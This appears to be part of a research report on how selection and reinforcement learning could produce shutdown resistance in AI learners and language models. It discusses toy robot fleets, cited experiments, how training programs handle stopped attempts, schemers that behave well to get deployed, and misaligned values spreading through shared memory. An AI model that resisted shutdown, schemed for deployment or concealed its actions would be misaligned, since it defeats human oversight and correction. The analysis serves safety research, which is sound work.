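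A direct test would train three matched groups of learners. The first would lose reward during pauses, the second would be paused without losing reward, and the third would never be paused, to show how much resistance comes from training in general. Each group would then have the same opportunity to avoid a final shutdown, signalled in a way that was new to all of them.

The group without pauses matters because resistance can appear after training that has no obvious connection with shutdown. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of ordinary-looking examples that would change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They chose 64 of these sets for a study with human readers. An eighth of the 64 were designed to produce resistance to shutdown, but 67% made a small model express such resistance more often.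 Ye and colleagues think the training made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. Without a group that was never paused, researchers could easily mistake that kind of change for an effect of the pauses.

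## Can selection produce survival-seeking that no single learner could learn?

Selection can produce survival-seeking because it doesn't require an update after shutdown. When a robot stops for good, the makeup of its group changes even though the robot's own parameters don't. How much survival-seeking selection can produce depends on whether anything replaces the missing robots.

### Filtering and breeding

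*Filtering* removes some learners and leaves the others as they are. *Breeding* also makes copies of the survivors, with small changes in the copies.

Suppose that, of 1,000 cleaning robots with fixed habits, 990 always carry on in the warning state and ten always dodge. Each warning stops half of the robots that carry on, so after five warnings only 1 in 32 of those is left, along with all ten dodgers.

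| Warnings so far | Robots that carry on | Robots that dodge | Share that dodge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 5 | 31 | 10 | 24% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

After ten warnings nearly all of the fleet avoids shutdown, but filtering can only keep habits that already exist. If all 1,000 robots had carried on despite the warnings, the whole fleet would have been shut down. Filtering also rarely works for a habit with many parts. If dodging took five independent features, each present in one robot in a hundred, only one robot in ten billion would have all five by chance. A developer who trains several language models and keeps the one with the best test results is also filtering.

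Breeding can produce habits that none of the first robots had. Suppose half of them never dodge and half dodge 10% of the time, which raises their chance of surviving a warning from 50% to 55%. Filtering alone could at best leave a fleet that dodges 10% of the time. But if copies of the survivors refill the fleet, and each copy's chance of dodging is up to five points above or below its parent's, some copies will dodge 15% of the time. Those copies will survive a little more often, and their own copies will vary around 15%. After enough rounds, most of the fleet will dodge nearly every time. A habit with five parts can also build up one part at a time, as long as each part helps survival by itself.

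Breeding doesn't require a reward. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a Harvard project in which small neural networks in a virtual world receive no learning signal and change only through mutation. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) turned Atari games and robot simulations into environments where programs only had to survive and replicate. The programs evolved complex behaviour, including creative solutions to difficult problems. The evolution strategies that learned to disable an off switch in Langlois and Everitt's experiment are closely related, but they select by reward.

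### When the survivors also learn

Filtering can change what reinforcement teaches, even if every update comes from a survivor. Suppose the robots in a fleet at first choose at random whether to dodge or carry on in the warning state. Half of them dodge, and all of these survive. Of the half that carry on, only half survive. So two in three survivors of the first warning dodged.

Suppose the survivors now learn by the basic policy-gradient rule, without a baseline. The return is 9 for dodging and 10 for carrying on and surviving, so the rule strongly reinforces whatever the robot did. With a step size of 0.1, a robot that dodged is now 71% likely to dodge at the next warning. For a robot that carried on and survived, the chance of dodging drops to 27%, and most of these robots soon disappear.

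| Warning | Survivors who dodged: no learning | Full return | Return minus a baseline of 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 72% | 66% |
| 3 | 67% | 77% | 64% |
| 4 | 67% | 82% | 63% |

The middle column of results shows dodging becoming entrenched, although no update ever responded to a shutdown. This took both learning and the danger of shutdown. The share that dodges would stay at two thirds if there were no learning, and without the danger the same updates would tilt the fleet slightly toward carrying on, which earns 10 while dodging earns 9.

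A baseline removes the effect because it makes the update depend on the difference between the actions. With a baseline of 9.5, as before, the reward for dodging is slightly below average and the reward for a lucky survival is slightly above it, so every survivor becomes a little less likely to dodge, including those that survived by dodging. The dodgers remain in the majority for now, but only because filtering keeps removing the other robots.

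Most modern algorithms use some kind of baseline, but the effect can still occur while a learned baseline is inaccurate. If a robot's value estimate starts at 0, its first few updates reinforce nearly everything it does, as if there were no baseline. By the time the estimate becomes accurate, the robot may have settled into a habit.

Q-learning can get stuck in a similar way. If both estimates start at 0 and the robot dodges first, its estimate for dodging rises to 0.9 while its estimate for carrying on stays at 0. It will then dodge except when it picks an action at random. After ten dodges, the estimate for dodging is about 5.9, and the robot would have to survive carrying on at least nine times to raise that estimate higher. Only one robot in 512 would survive nine attempts. Q-learning would eventually give carrying on the higher estimate, but almost none of the robots that started by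 dodging would survive long enough for that to happen.

### Selection around learners that ignore the future

In these examples, selection happened through the off switch. Engineers also build selection into training deliberately. An *outer loop* compares, copies or discards whole learners, while each one learns in its own *inner loop*. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that such an outer loop can produce behaviour that the inner loop consistently discourages.

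Krueger and colleagues were concerned with systems such as news recommenders. A recommender that predicts clicks can improve by predicting better, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. One way to discourage this manipulation is to make the learner *myopic*, with a discount factor of 0, so that it has no incentive to make its users more predictable. They tested whether a learner set up this way ignores the future.

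Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and the previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current step's reward and takes 1 from the next step's. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −1/2, so cooperating is better in the long run. But a myopic learner, which counts only immediate reward, should defect. The learner can't see its previous action. Its policy is a single number that sets its chance of defecting, and it learns by the basic policy-gradient rule.

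For the outer loop, Krueger and colleagues used *population-based training*, a method that engineers normally use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It works as follows:

1. Many learners train in parallel for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. The outer loop ranks them, here by their reward on the last step of the interval.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including both their parameters and their settings.
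4. It randomly changes the settings of all the learners, but not their parameters, and training resumes.

The policy-gradient learners almost never ended up cooperating without the outer loop, but they often did with it, provided the population was large and the interval short. The experiment used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain a few learners that cooperate by chance, and a shorter interval gives the outer loop more opportunities to copy them before their own updates train them to defect.

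Cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step. This was unexpected, since an outer loop that compares rewards from only one step seems no more far-sighted than the learners. Krueger and colleagues explain it with a population of five cooperators. If one of them switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 and the outer loop copies it. At the next step, its earlier defection lowers its reward to −1/2, and it drops to the bottom of the ranking. A defector does well only when its predecessor cooperated, and after that the remaining cooperators earn more. The outer loop in effect uses a learner's current reward as evidence of its past behavior.

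Two further experiments separated the effect of this correlation from that of the longer time horizon. In one, a policy-gradient outer loop adjusted the parameters to maximise total reward over each interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if it worked through the longer horizon alone.

The other experiment had no outer loop. A Q-learner with γ = 0, which tried a random action 10% of the time, settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of the five runs that the paper shows first. With γ = 0, Q-learning just averages the rewards that followed each action. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But the learner usually repeats its previous action, so most of its defections follow a defection and earn −1/2, while most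 of its cooperations follow a cooperation and earn 0. The two averages end up close together, and the learner can keep cooperating.

This happened in 10 of the full set of 30 runs, a lower rate than the first five runs suggest. Each learner started with one invented memory of defecting after a defection, in an environment set to treat its previous action as cooperation. Without a prepared start of this kind, the learner always defected. The result still shows that a myopic learner can appear to show foresight without selection.

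Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the dilemma, this reduced cooperation to near the level without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and an interval of one step. None of the Q-learners came to cooperate most of the time.

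In a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, population-based training made the recommenders faster at learning to predict clicks, but it also made users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Swapping didn't noticeably reduce it, perhaps because the simulated audiences diverged and each came to need a different recommender.

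### From future reward to survival

The hidden incentive in the dilemma was future reward, not survival. No action affected how long a learner lasted, and the outer loop overwrote learners only because others scored better. The result applies to shutdown only if the learner's behaviour affects whether it gets shut down, copies inherit this behaviour, and a shutdown counts against the learner in the outer loop. If the engineers restart every stopped learner with the same parameters and leave the lost time out of its score, selection does not favour learners that avoid shutdown.

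How the outer loop scores learners also matters. Suppose 100 robots with γ = 0 go through an interval with one warning. Half of them dodge. Of the 50 that carry on, 25 survive and 25 are stopped. Those 25 survivors each earn 1 more than a dodger. If the outer loop ranks robots by total reward and copies the best 20 over the worst 20, it replaces 20 stopped robots with copies of robots that carried on and survived, so the share of dodgers stays at one half.

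If selection ranks the robots by reward on the last step, as Krueger and colleagues did, all 75 survivors tie. About 13 of the 20 copies would then be dodgers, raising their share to 63%. Ranking by total reward can also favour dodging if the interval is long enough. After five warnings, only one or two of the 50 robots that carried on would still be running, so most of the top 20 would be dodgers. Short intervals encouraged cooperation in the dilemma, but selection for avoiding a 50% risk may need longer ones, because enough of the robots that carry on must be shut down first.

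Between rounds of copying, the inner loop counteracts this selection, because each myopic robot's own updates train it to carry on rather than dodge shutdown. Whether the fleet ends up dodging depends on how fast the robots learn compared with how often the outer loop replaces them.

Context swapping would be less useful against selection for survival. It works when the benefit of an action stays in the environment for the next learner. A robot that avoids shutdown keeps the benefit when it is swapped out, unless the off switch stops whichever robot is in that environment.

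### A language model trained on what gained it storage

Selection can also act on the records that a learner trains on. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model generates its own training data and the environment determines which data is kept. To avoid *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the measure of success, they replaced the reward with what they call environmental viability, meaning that a behaviour counts only if it has a lasting effect that helps the system continue.

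In practice this meant storage space, which could hold backups of the agent and its data. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, worked in a simulated network of Linux machines. It explored, listed strategies for gaining space, then wrote and ran code to carry them out. Every step of a run became a training example, but only if the run gained space overall.

Each round produced 4,500 rows of data. The researchers added 500 rows of older material to preserve general skills, then trained the model to imitate the examples. They started each round from the original model and trained a new set of add-on parameters, so the only thing one version inherited from another was the record of successful behaviour.

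Three lines of models followed the same procedure for the first five versions, then trained on different selections of past data:

| Line | Data used from the sixth version on | Space freed by version 1 | Space freed by version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | All earlier rounds | 3.1% | 16.6% |
| Miri | The three most recent rounds | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| Katalin | The three best rounds | 4.3% | 5.7%, after a peak of 11.6% |

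The gains also carried over to Windows machines, where Terese's last version freed 15.7% of the space, compared with 3.6% for the original model. Over time the models mostly dropped or merged strategies and seldom invented new ones, as we would expect from filtering. Scores on a standard coding test fell by 2 to 3.5 percentage points.

Katalin's performance collapsed at version 12 and stayed low at version 13. Dodgson and colleagues think that picking only the best rounds combined incompatible strategies from different periods, and they take the second bad version as a sign of real divergence. But both versions were trained from the same original model on the same three rounds, so version 13 confirms that this data gives poor results but doesn't show a continuing decline. With only one line per method, it's hard to say whether choosing the best rounds is a bad rule or this particular choice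 was unlucky.

Dodgson and colleagues conclude that the models also learned to write code that failed on purpose, because error messages gave them information and extra turns. During data collection, the share of Terese's code that ran correctly at the first attempt rose to 55% by version 3, then fell to zero from version 6 on. The share that ran at all, including after corrections, rose from 21% in version 1 to 85% in version 13. The pattern was less clear in separate tests, where Terese's version 11 got 35% right at the first attempt.

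There is a simpler explanation. Every step of a successful run received the same credit, including failed first attempts, and runs with corrections produced more rows than runs without them. Training on these rows would make failed first attempts more common even if they didn't help the model. Comparing these results with training in which each successful run contributed the same number of rows could separate the two explanations. If the simpler one is right, selection favoured behaviour that put more copies of itself into the training data, an unintended kind of persistence.

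The experiment is weaker evidence about survival-seeking than its title suggests. The instructions gave the model the goal of finding and freeing up space for future backups, so selection didn't have to create that goal. No model died, either. A failed run didn't go into the training data, but the model went on to the next run, and the researchers kept training the Katalin line after its collapse. If a model made the simulated network unusable, the program generated a new one.

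Storage is also only a proxy for survival, since free space preserves nothing unless someone stores a backup in it. The experiment does show that filtering a model's behaviour by its consequences, then training the model to imitate what remains, can build considerable skill without a conventional reward. If a similar filter dropped every run that ended in a shutdown, the model would learn to imitate the runs that didn't.

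### Inheriting a fear

Selection can also work on the reward function, and this gives the clearest case of survival-seeking that no single learner could have acquired alone.

Suppose each cleaning robot inherits an extra penalty for carrying on when the warning light is on. With a penalty of 2, a survived attempt at carrying on is worth 1 − 2 + 9 = 8, while dodging is still worth 9, so a Q-learner learns to dodge even with no shutdown in its data. If it has been carrying on and values the warning state at 8, its first dodge gives a prediction error of +1. Any penalty above 1 teaches the robot to dodge. Robots with a smaller penalty learn to carry on, and most of them disappear before they leave many copies.

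In this arrangement, ordinary updates reinforce the dodge in each robot, but selection over earlier generations produced the penalty that drives those updates. A robot that started without the penalty could not have learned from its own record that it needed one.

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early system of this kind in 1991. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that evolution set the starting weights of two neural networks, one for choosing actions and one for evaluating situations. The evaluation network supplied the signal that trained the action network during the agent's life. The 2020 paper calls a reward function aligned with evolution if maximising the reward also maximises the agent's fitness. Evolution produces such reward functions slowly, and the best reward keeps changing when many agents are learning at once. *Habitats* (2026) also combines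 evolution with learning, but it evolves only the rewards, which are written as computer programs. Each new program trains a fresh policy.

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated evolution without an overall fitness score. Their agents gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and staying alive. Low energy and old age make death more likely, and high energy makes having a child more likely. The child inherits, with small random changes, two numbers that set how rewarding food and movement are. It doesn't inherit its parent's policy, so it has to learn how to behave from scratch.

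The two numbers began near 0. After 300 to 400 generations, the reward for food was positive in nearly all agents in all five runs, usually above 4, with a maximum of 10. The reward for movement became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that rewarding movement helps newborn agents explore before they have found any food. In a smaller world with plentiful food, the rewards hardly evolved, because agents survived well enough without them.

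Kanagawa and Doya's next simulation, in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), added predators. The prey also inherited a reward for seeing a predator and another for seeing other prey. A negative reward for seeing predators works as fear, and the paper makes it innate because individuals "cannot learn from death". The rewards again started near 0, and each run lasted almost 500 prey generations.

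Fear became the majority trait in three of the five runs. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong attraction to other prey, and they seem to have relied on staying in groups. Both types coexisted in every run. In one run, the fearful prey began as the minority but eventually outnumbered the social ones. Prey evolved stronger fear when predators had larger mouths, which made prey easier to catch.

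The researchers then replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took away 10 units of energy. An agent usually needs about 20 to 30 units to reproduce, so a fall was a serious loss, but some agents survived three or four. In all five reported runs, the agents evolved to find pitfalls rewarding, even though many died there, probably because uneaten food collected around them. Kanagawa and Doya attribute the difference from the predator results partly to the pitfalls being less lethal. But the pitfalls also stood still and changed where the food was, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of lethality.

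These simulations show that selection can produce a reward that teaches each new learner to avoid a deadly threat, but doesn't always do so. Selection keeps whatever leaves more copies, which can be a liking for company or for dangerous places with good food. A fleet of robots under similar selection might come to avoid the off switch, or to do something else that keeps its numbers up.

The psychologist Robert Bolles made a similar argument about real animals in 1970. Laboratory theories supposed that animals learn to avoid danger by trial and error, much as the rodents in the shock boxes did. Bolles objected that a predator may kill a wild animal at its first mistake, before it can learn. He concluded that prey must have innate defences, mainly fleeing, freezing and fighting. His theory predicts that animals will learn an avoidance response quickly only if it is one of these innate defences.

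The theory explains some otherwise puzzling results. Rats readily jump or run from a shock but have great difficulty learning to press a lever to prevent one. According to the textbook *Ecological Learning Theory*, pigeons quickly learn to avoid a shock by flapping their wings but have great difficulty learning to avoid one by pecking a key. The textbook also criticises the theory for giving no independent way to tell which responses are innate defences. Without one, researchers can too easily count a response as innate just because animals learned it fast. The theory is also based mostly on rats, and other species defend themselves differently.

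Prey can also learn to recognise predators. *Predator metamorphosis and its consequence for prey risk assessment* reports that some species recognise predators they have never met, probably where the two have long lived together, while others have to learn. Surviving a single attack is often enough, as is seeing an attack on another animal or smelling the chemicals that injured prey release. In the last two cases, the animal can learn from another's death, as a robot does when it trains on the recorded shutdown of another copy.

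## Which shutdowns does the training of language models learn from?

A language model can learn from being stopped during training if the training program scores the interrupted attempt. Once a model is in use, its parameters usually stay fixed, so a shutdown then can affect later models only through what developers decide to train and release next.

### Scored and dropped attempts

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*. Later they use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as fixing software bugs. A common procedure has four steps:

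1. Several copies of the model, often 8 to 32, attempt the same task separately. Each works in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment.
2. A set of tests or another model gives each attempt a single score.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score.
4. An update makes everything the model wrote in an above-average attempt likelier, and everything it wrote in a below-average attempt less likely.

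The baseline is the group's average score. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes training with the difference between an attempt's score and this average. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, also divide that difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Each attempt gets only one score, so its first step receives as much credit as its last, and nothing that happens after the attempt counts toward that score.

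When the program stops an attempt early, one copy ends, but the trainer and the shared parameters remain. The effect on the model then depends on whether the trainer scores the attempt or drops it. Suppose eight copies of the cleaning robot's policy reach the warning state. Four dodge and four carry on, and operators stop two of the four that carry on. Each attempt's score is its return.

| Attempt | Score | Difference from average if stopped attempts are scored | Difference if they are dropped |
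|---|---|---|---|
| Dodged (4 robots) | 9 | +1.75 | −0.33 |
| Carried on and survived (2) | 10 | +2.75 | +0.67 |
| Carried on and stopped (2) | 1 | −6.25 | no update |

If the program scores all eight attempts, the average is 7.25. The four robots that carried on score 1.75 below that on average, so the update favours dodging. If it instead drops the two stopped attempts, the average of the other six is 9.33 and the update favours carrying on. Dropping them teaches the model the same wrong lesson as final shutdown, even though the trainer is still there and could have recorded the stop.

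### What training programs do with a stopped attempt

Methods that cut attempts short need a rule for how an unfinished attempt contributes to learning, as the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Recent training programs mostly score attempts that reach a limit and drop those that fail because of an equipment fault.

In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a bug-fixing model gets 0 for an attempt if it uses up its 100 turns without fixing the bug. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) also gives 0 to attempts that time out or run out of memory. In *KLong* (2026), tasks can take more than 12 hours, so the program ends attempts at a time limit and a judge model scores whatever they have produced. *FrogNano* (2026) gives half credit to an attempt that hits a limit with a correct solution, and none to a failure. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) instead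 excludes from training any responses that are too long or reach the maximum number of turns, along with failures caused by server errors.

Equipment faults can affect many training attempts. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of early training attempts in which about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. In the same project's training, timeouts from overloaded disks invalidated another 6–7% of attempts until engineers fixed the problem. *ClawGym II* (2026) excludes attempts with sandbox failures from both the average and the update.

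GLM-5's developers exclude crashed attempts as well. If more than half the group remains, they fill the gaps by repeating valid attempts, and otherwise they drop the whole group. If the robot carried on in all eight attempts of a group and was stopped in four, the whole group would be dropped, because only half of it would remain.

Dropping crashed attempts is reasonable if the crashes have nothing to do with what the model did. A random server fault is no evidence against the work it interrupted, and dropping such attempts doesn't favour one behaviour over another. But dropping attempts biases the training data when the model's own behaviour causes the stop. Pu and colleagues therefore give 0 to an attempt that times out because the model wrote an infinite loop, but drop an attempt if the server reports an internal fault. They acknowledge that the server can wrongly report a fault the model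 caused as an internal one, which makes the training data look too favourable. They didn't log how many attempts they dropped, so the size of this bias is unknown.

Whether a model learns from an operator's intervention would also depend on how the training program records it. Suppose the operator stops an attempt during training because the model has started deleting files it shouldn't touch. If the program records a lost connection and drops the attempt, no update penalises the deletion. If it records a failure, the update discourages the deletion, but it may also favour attempts in which the model deleted files without the operator noticing.

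### An experiment with missing attempts

The clearest evidence of what dropping attempts can do comes from overlong answers. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) used PPO, an actor-critic method, to train a model with 9 billion parameters on 200 programming problems. The program cut off any answer that reached 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words).

When the researchers excluded truncated answers from both actor and critic training, the average score of completed answers rose. But the share of truncated answers approached 100%, and the overall score stayed low. They saw truncation rise in mathematics training too.

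Zhou and colleagues show why the training allows this. With an accurate critic, dropping the truncated answers changes the quantity that the updates increase from the expected reward to the expected reward *given that the answer is complete*. The model can therefore improve by this measure while completing fewer answers. If the cleaning robot dodges with probability p, the two quantities are

$$\text{expected return given survival} = \frac{9p + 0.5(1-p) \times 10}{p + 0.5(1-p)}$$

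$$\text{expected return overall} = 9p + 5.5(1-p)$$

As p rises from 0 to 1, the first falls from 10 to 9 while the second rises from 5.5 to 9. A robot trained only on completed attempts would therefore learn to carry on.

Zhou and colleagues found training more stable when they kept truncated answers in the critic's training and dropped them only from the actor's. This would partly remedy the robot's problem. The baseline would again reflect the shutdowns, but no update would directly penalise the attempts that ended in one. If the robot started out dodging half the time, the updates would favour dodging until it dodged about 71% of the time. At that point the baseline is 8, and dodging scores 1 above it. Carrying on and surviving scores 2 above it, but half of the attempts at carrying on leave no update, so the average gain per attempt is also 1. The updates then favour neither action.

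Engineers usually make these choices to improve performance. *DAPO* (2025) reports that penalising truncated answers disrupted training, because it could punish sound reasoning for being long, and that excluding them from the update helped. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found the same in an early training stage with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In the last stage, with a limit of about 32,000, penalising truncated answers gave better results and shorter answers. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, likewise found that with a limit of 20,000 tokens, models tended to write longer answers when training excluded truncated ones.

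A scored stop can also teach a model to stop early, depending on the other rewards. *Arctic-SWE* explains that if a program penalises length, an attempt that breaks off after two turns can outscore one that fails after a hundred. This resembles the termination bias in imitation learning. *Arctic-SWE* guards against it by giving −1 to attempts that end because a response was cut off midway, though its main run had no length penalty.

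### When a scored stop would teach resistance

Most of these stops come at fixed limits that the model can't change, so the updates mostly teach it to finish in time. They would reinforce resistance if the model prevented the stop in some attempts, for instance by extending its own time limit, and those attempts scored better as a result.

Such an attempt has to occur before an update can reinforce it. With scores of only 0 and 1, a group produces a learning signal only if it contains both successes and failures. Pu and colleagues give the probability of this as

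$$P = 1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$$

where q is the chance that one attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts. Suppose a model can complete a task only by getting around a stop, and does so 5% of the time. A group of eight has a 34% chance of producing a signal, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance. If no attempt ever gets around the stop, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing about resisting.

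Redwood Research notes that the group comparison could also reinforce an attempt that sabotages the other attempts' rewards. In the robot example, suppose one dodging robot got another dodging robot stopped, reducing the second robot's score from 9 to 1. The group average would fall to 6.25, and the first robot's advantage would grow from 1.75 to 2.75. The method could therefore reinforce shutting down other copies, though copies in separate sandboxes would rarely have the chance.

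### Sessions, retirement and learning from use

When a user closes a chat with a deployed model, one running copy stops, but the model's parameters don't change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training, freezing, evaluation and deployment. Developers may later train a new version on records of how people used the old one. A closed session or the old version's retirement can affect the new version only if it appears in those records.

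Some deployed systems, such as Cursor Tab, learn from use. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing as people use it, had not arrived at scale for the most advanced models. The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats powerful agents that learn this way mostly as a future development. It says companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents whose updates are hard to interpret and can change the model without limit.

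Memory features are more common. They let a model look up earlier conversations or read notes from previous sessions, but they don't change its parameters, so a model can remember a user's name without having received an update.

A model that did learn from use could be affected by endings that nobody thought of as shutdowns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates on user satisfaction. Users often object when it refuses a request, many with legitimate reasons, so it gradually refuses less. If users also tended to leave after certain replies, and the program counted an early exit as a failure, updates would favour replies that kept the session going, even if the assistant had no concept of shutdown.

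### Motives that get a model deployed

Developers test models before release and may discard those that behave badly. A discarded model receives no update, but its rejection affects which models people use. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to analyse this selection together with reward in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025).

Their model is about *cognitive patterns*, computations inside an AI system that influence its actions. It predicts that a pattern will gain influence if the behaviour it produces causes it to gain influence. Mallen and Shlegeris call this selection even when it works through reward. For the question of shutdown, it helps to separate the steps:

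| Step | What changes | Process |
|---|---|---|
| The program scores attempts and updates the model | The parameters of one learner | Reinforcement |
| Developers test several versions and release one | Which version is in use | Selection by filtering |
| Developers dislike a result, change the training and start again | What the next version is like | Selection, closer to breeding |
| Developers withdraw a released model | Which version is in use | Selection by filtering |

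Using the model means tracing how an action could lead to influence in deployment. In the essay's example, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for a good score from another model. A pattern that aims for a high reward number in the log files will do well if it passes more tests, but it will not gain influence by editing the logs, because the update uses the real reward.

If reward is all that matters, several kinds of motive do equally well:

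- *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that deployment would help them get, such as long-term power, and behave well in training for that reason.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests and impressing the model that gives the scores.

Wanting reward and wanting to be deployed can lead to different behavior when developers select among models. In an *honest test*, developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should take the offer, even if the developers then won't release it. In a January 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen argues that a *deployment influence-seeker*, which wants to be the model doing the work, would turn the offer down.

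Suppose a developer has three finished models that earn the same reward in training. One wants reward, one wants to be deployed, and one wants only to follow its instructions. The honest test exposes the first model, but the other two pass. If the developer discards every model that fails, a larger share of the remaining models want to be deployed, although no update has reinforced that wish. Training a failing model to pass would be reinforcement, and the model may only learn to recognise such tests.

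Wanting to be deployed is an unusual form of survival-seeking. A model with this motive would have little reason to mind the end of a chat, since other copies would still be running. It might even accept shutdown in a test to avoid being withdrawn. The motive would matter more if developers planned to replace the model, or if the model could make itself impossible to remove.

It is less clear where the motive would come from. Training can't respond to a withdrawal that happens later. Mallen suggests that because training never exercises a schemer's reasoning about why it wants to be deployed, the schemer might forget its reasons and be left wanting deployment for its own sake. A general goal could also grow stronger because it is useful across many tasks. The motive could plausibly form in either way, but that isn't evidence that it has, and Mallen expects real motives to be mixed.

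### Spread through shared memory

Notes that an AI keeps between sessions could spread a motive without any update. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. The AI writes a note about this in a memory bank that later copies read. Some copies adopt the concern and add more notes, until the concern affects most of the system's work.

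Mallen argues that values aimed at long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because a copy that holds them has a reason to shape later copies, while an AI that cares only about its current task does not. This spread is a kind of selection among notes, and it can happen without any change to the parameters.

The closest real cases are indirect. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes chatbot personas that persuaded users to start the same persona in other chats and to post its defining text online. In documented cases where language models tried to influence other models' training data, they were playing personas that valued self-preservation or self-replication. These personas needed people to spread their text, but copies of a model with a shared memory bank could pass it on directly.

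Memory could also pass on information about a shutdown that no update followed. For example, a note might record that an operator ended the last session after the agent changed its permissions. A later copy of the agent can reason from the note and either leave the permissions alone or change them again and hide it. Deleting the note removes its effect as long as the parameters are unchanged and no other copy has passed the information on. If the developer also trains the model on its memories, the effect may remain after the note is deleted.

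When Mallen wrote *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, there were no clear examples of misaligned values spreading through AI memory, and he called the risk speculative. A commenter argued that selection among text memories should be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, so if training hasn't produced power-seeking values, they are unlikely to emerge in deployment. The commenter added that this argument is weaker if developers work hard against such values in training and do nothing about them afterwards.

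### Prior knowledge, reflection and character training

These accounts predict which motives would do well under selection, but other influences may matter more. Mallen and Shlegeris think that pretraining still strongly shapes how current models behave. Many models probably finish reinforcement learning without exploiting flaws in the reward, because they never tried to during training. Models could likewise finish training without learning to avoid withdrawal, because they never tried to avoid it.

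The order of events also affects what a model learns. A model penalized for a trick early in training may never try a subtler version that would have worked. The robots that learned to dodge before they had ever carried on and survived were in a similar position.

A reader who recommended the behavioural selection essay objected that it leaves out reflection, which the reader expected to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. Through reflection, a model might notice that two of its goals conflict and decide which matters more. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that memory would preserve such conclusions, which a model otherwise loses when the session ends. Reflection could weaken or strengthen a wish to survive, so the objection only makes the essay's predictions less certain.

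Developers can also train a model's character directly. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, for example, expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its values after careful reflection. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make a model's values harder to override. For a model that keeps learning while in use, it suggests adding a small amount of character training before each daily redeployment.

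Regular practice may be necessary because later updates change the same parameters that hold the earlier lessons. *Arctic-SWE* gives some evidence from bug-fixing. Its training program stopped showing a model any task that it had solved in all eight attempts. The researchers retested some of these tasks at two points, 150 updates apart. The average score of a model with 4 billion parameters fell from about 0.95 to 0.85, while one with 9 billion lost at most 0.013 on any of the three sets of tasks. The smaller model's loss was not apparent from its score on the tasks it was still practising. Part of its decline came from badly formatted or cut-off responses, so it had not necessarily forgotten how to fix the bugs. These results also don't establish whether character training fades in the same way.

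## What do shutdown tests on current models show about the cause?

Some language models resist shutdown in tests, but researchers usually run these tests with the parameters frozen. The results therefore show a disposition and the circumstances that bring it out. They reveal something about its origin only where different origins would lead to different behaviour. The four main explanations do make some different predictions:

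| Explanation | Where the resistance comes from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced persistence | Rewards for finishing tasks strengthened the habit of getting past obstacles | Resistance grows during reinforcement learning, extends to other obstacles and ends when the task does |
| Imitation | Training text is full of people, and fictional machines, that cling to life | Resistance exists before reinforcement learning, depends on the text and grows when shutdown resembles death |
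| Reasoning from the goal | The model works out that it can't finish the task in its prompt while switched off | Resistance ends when the task is finished or the prompt puts shutdown first |
| Selection for survival | Models that avoided shutdown stayed in use or passed on their behaviour | Resistance appears even without an unfinished task, and surviving models resist more than discarded ones |

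A model could resist for several of these reasons at once.

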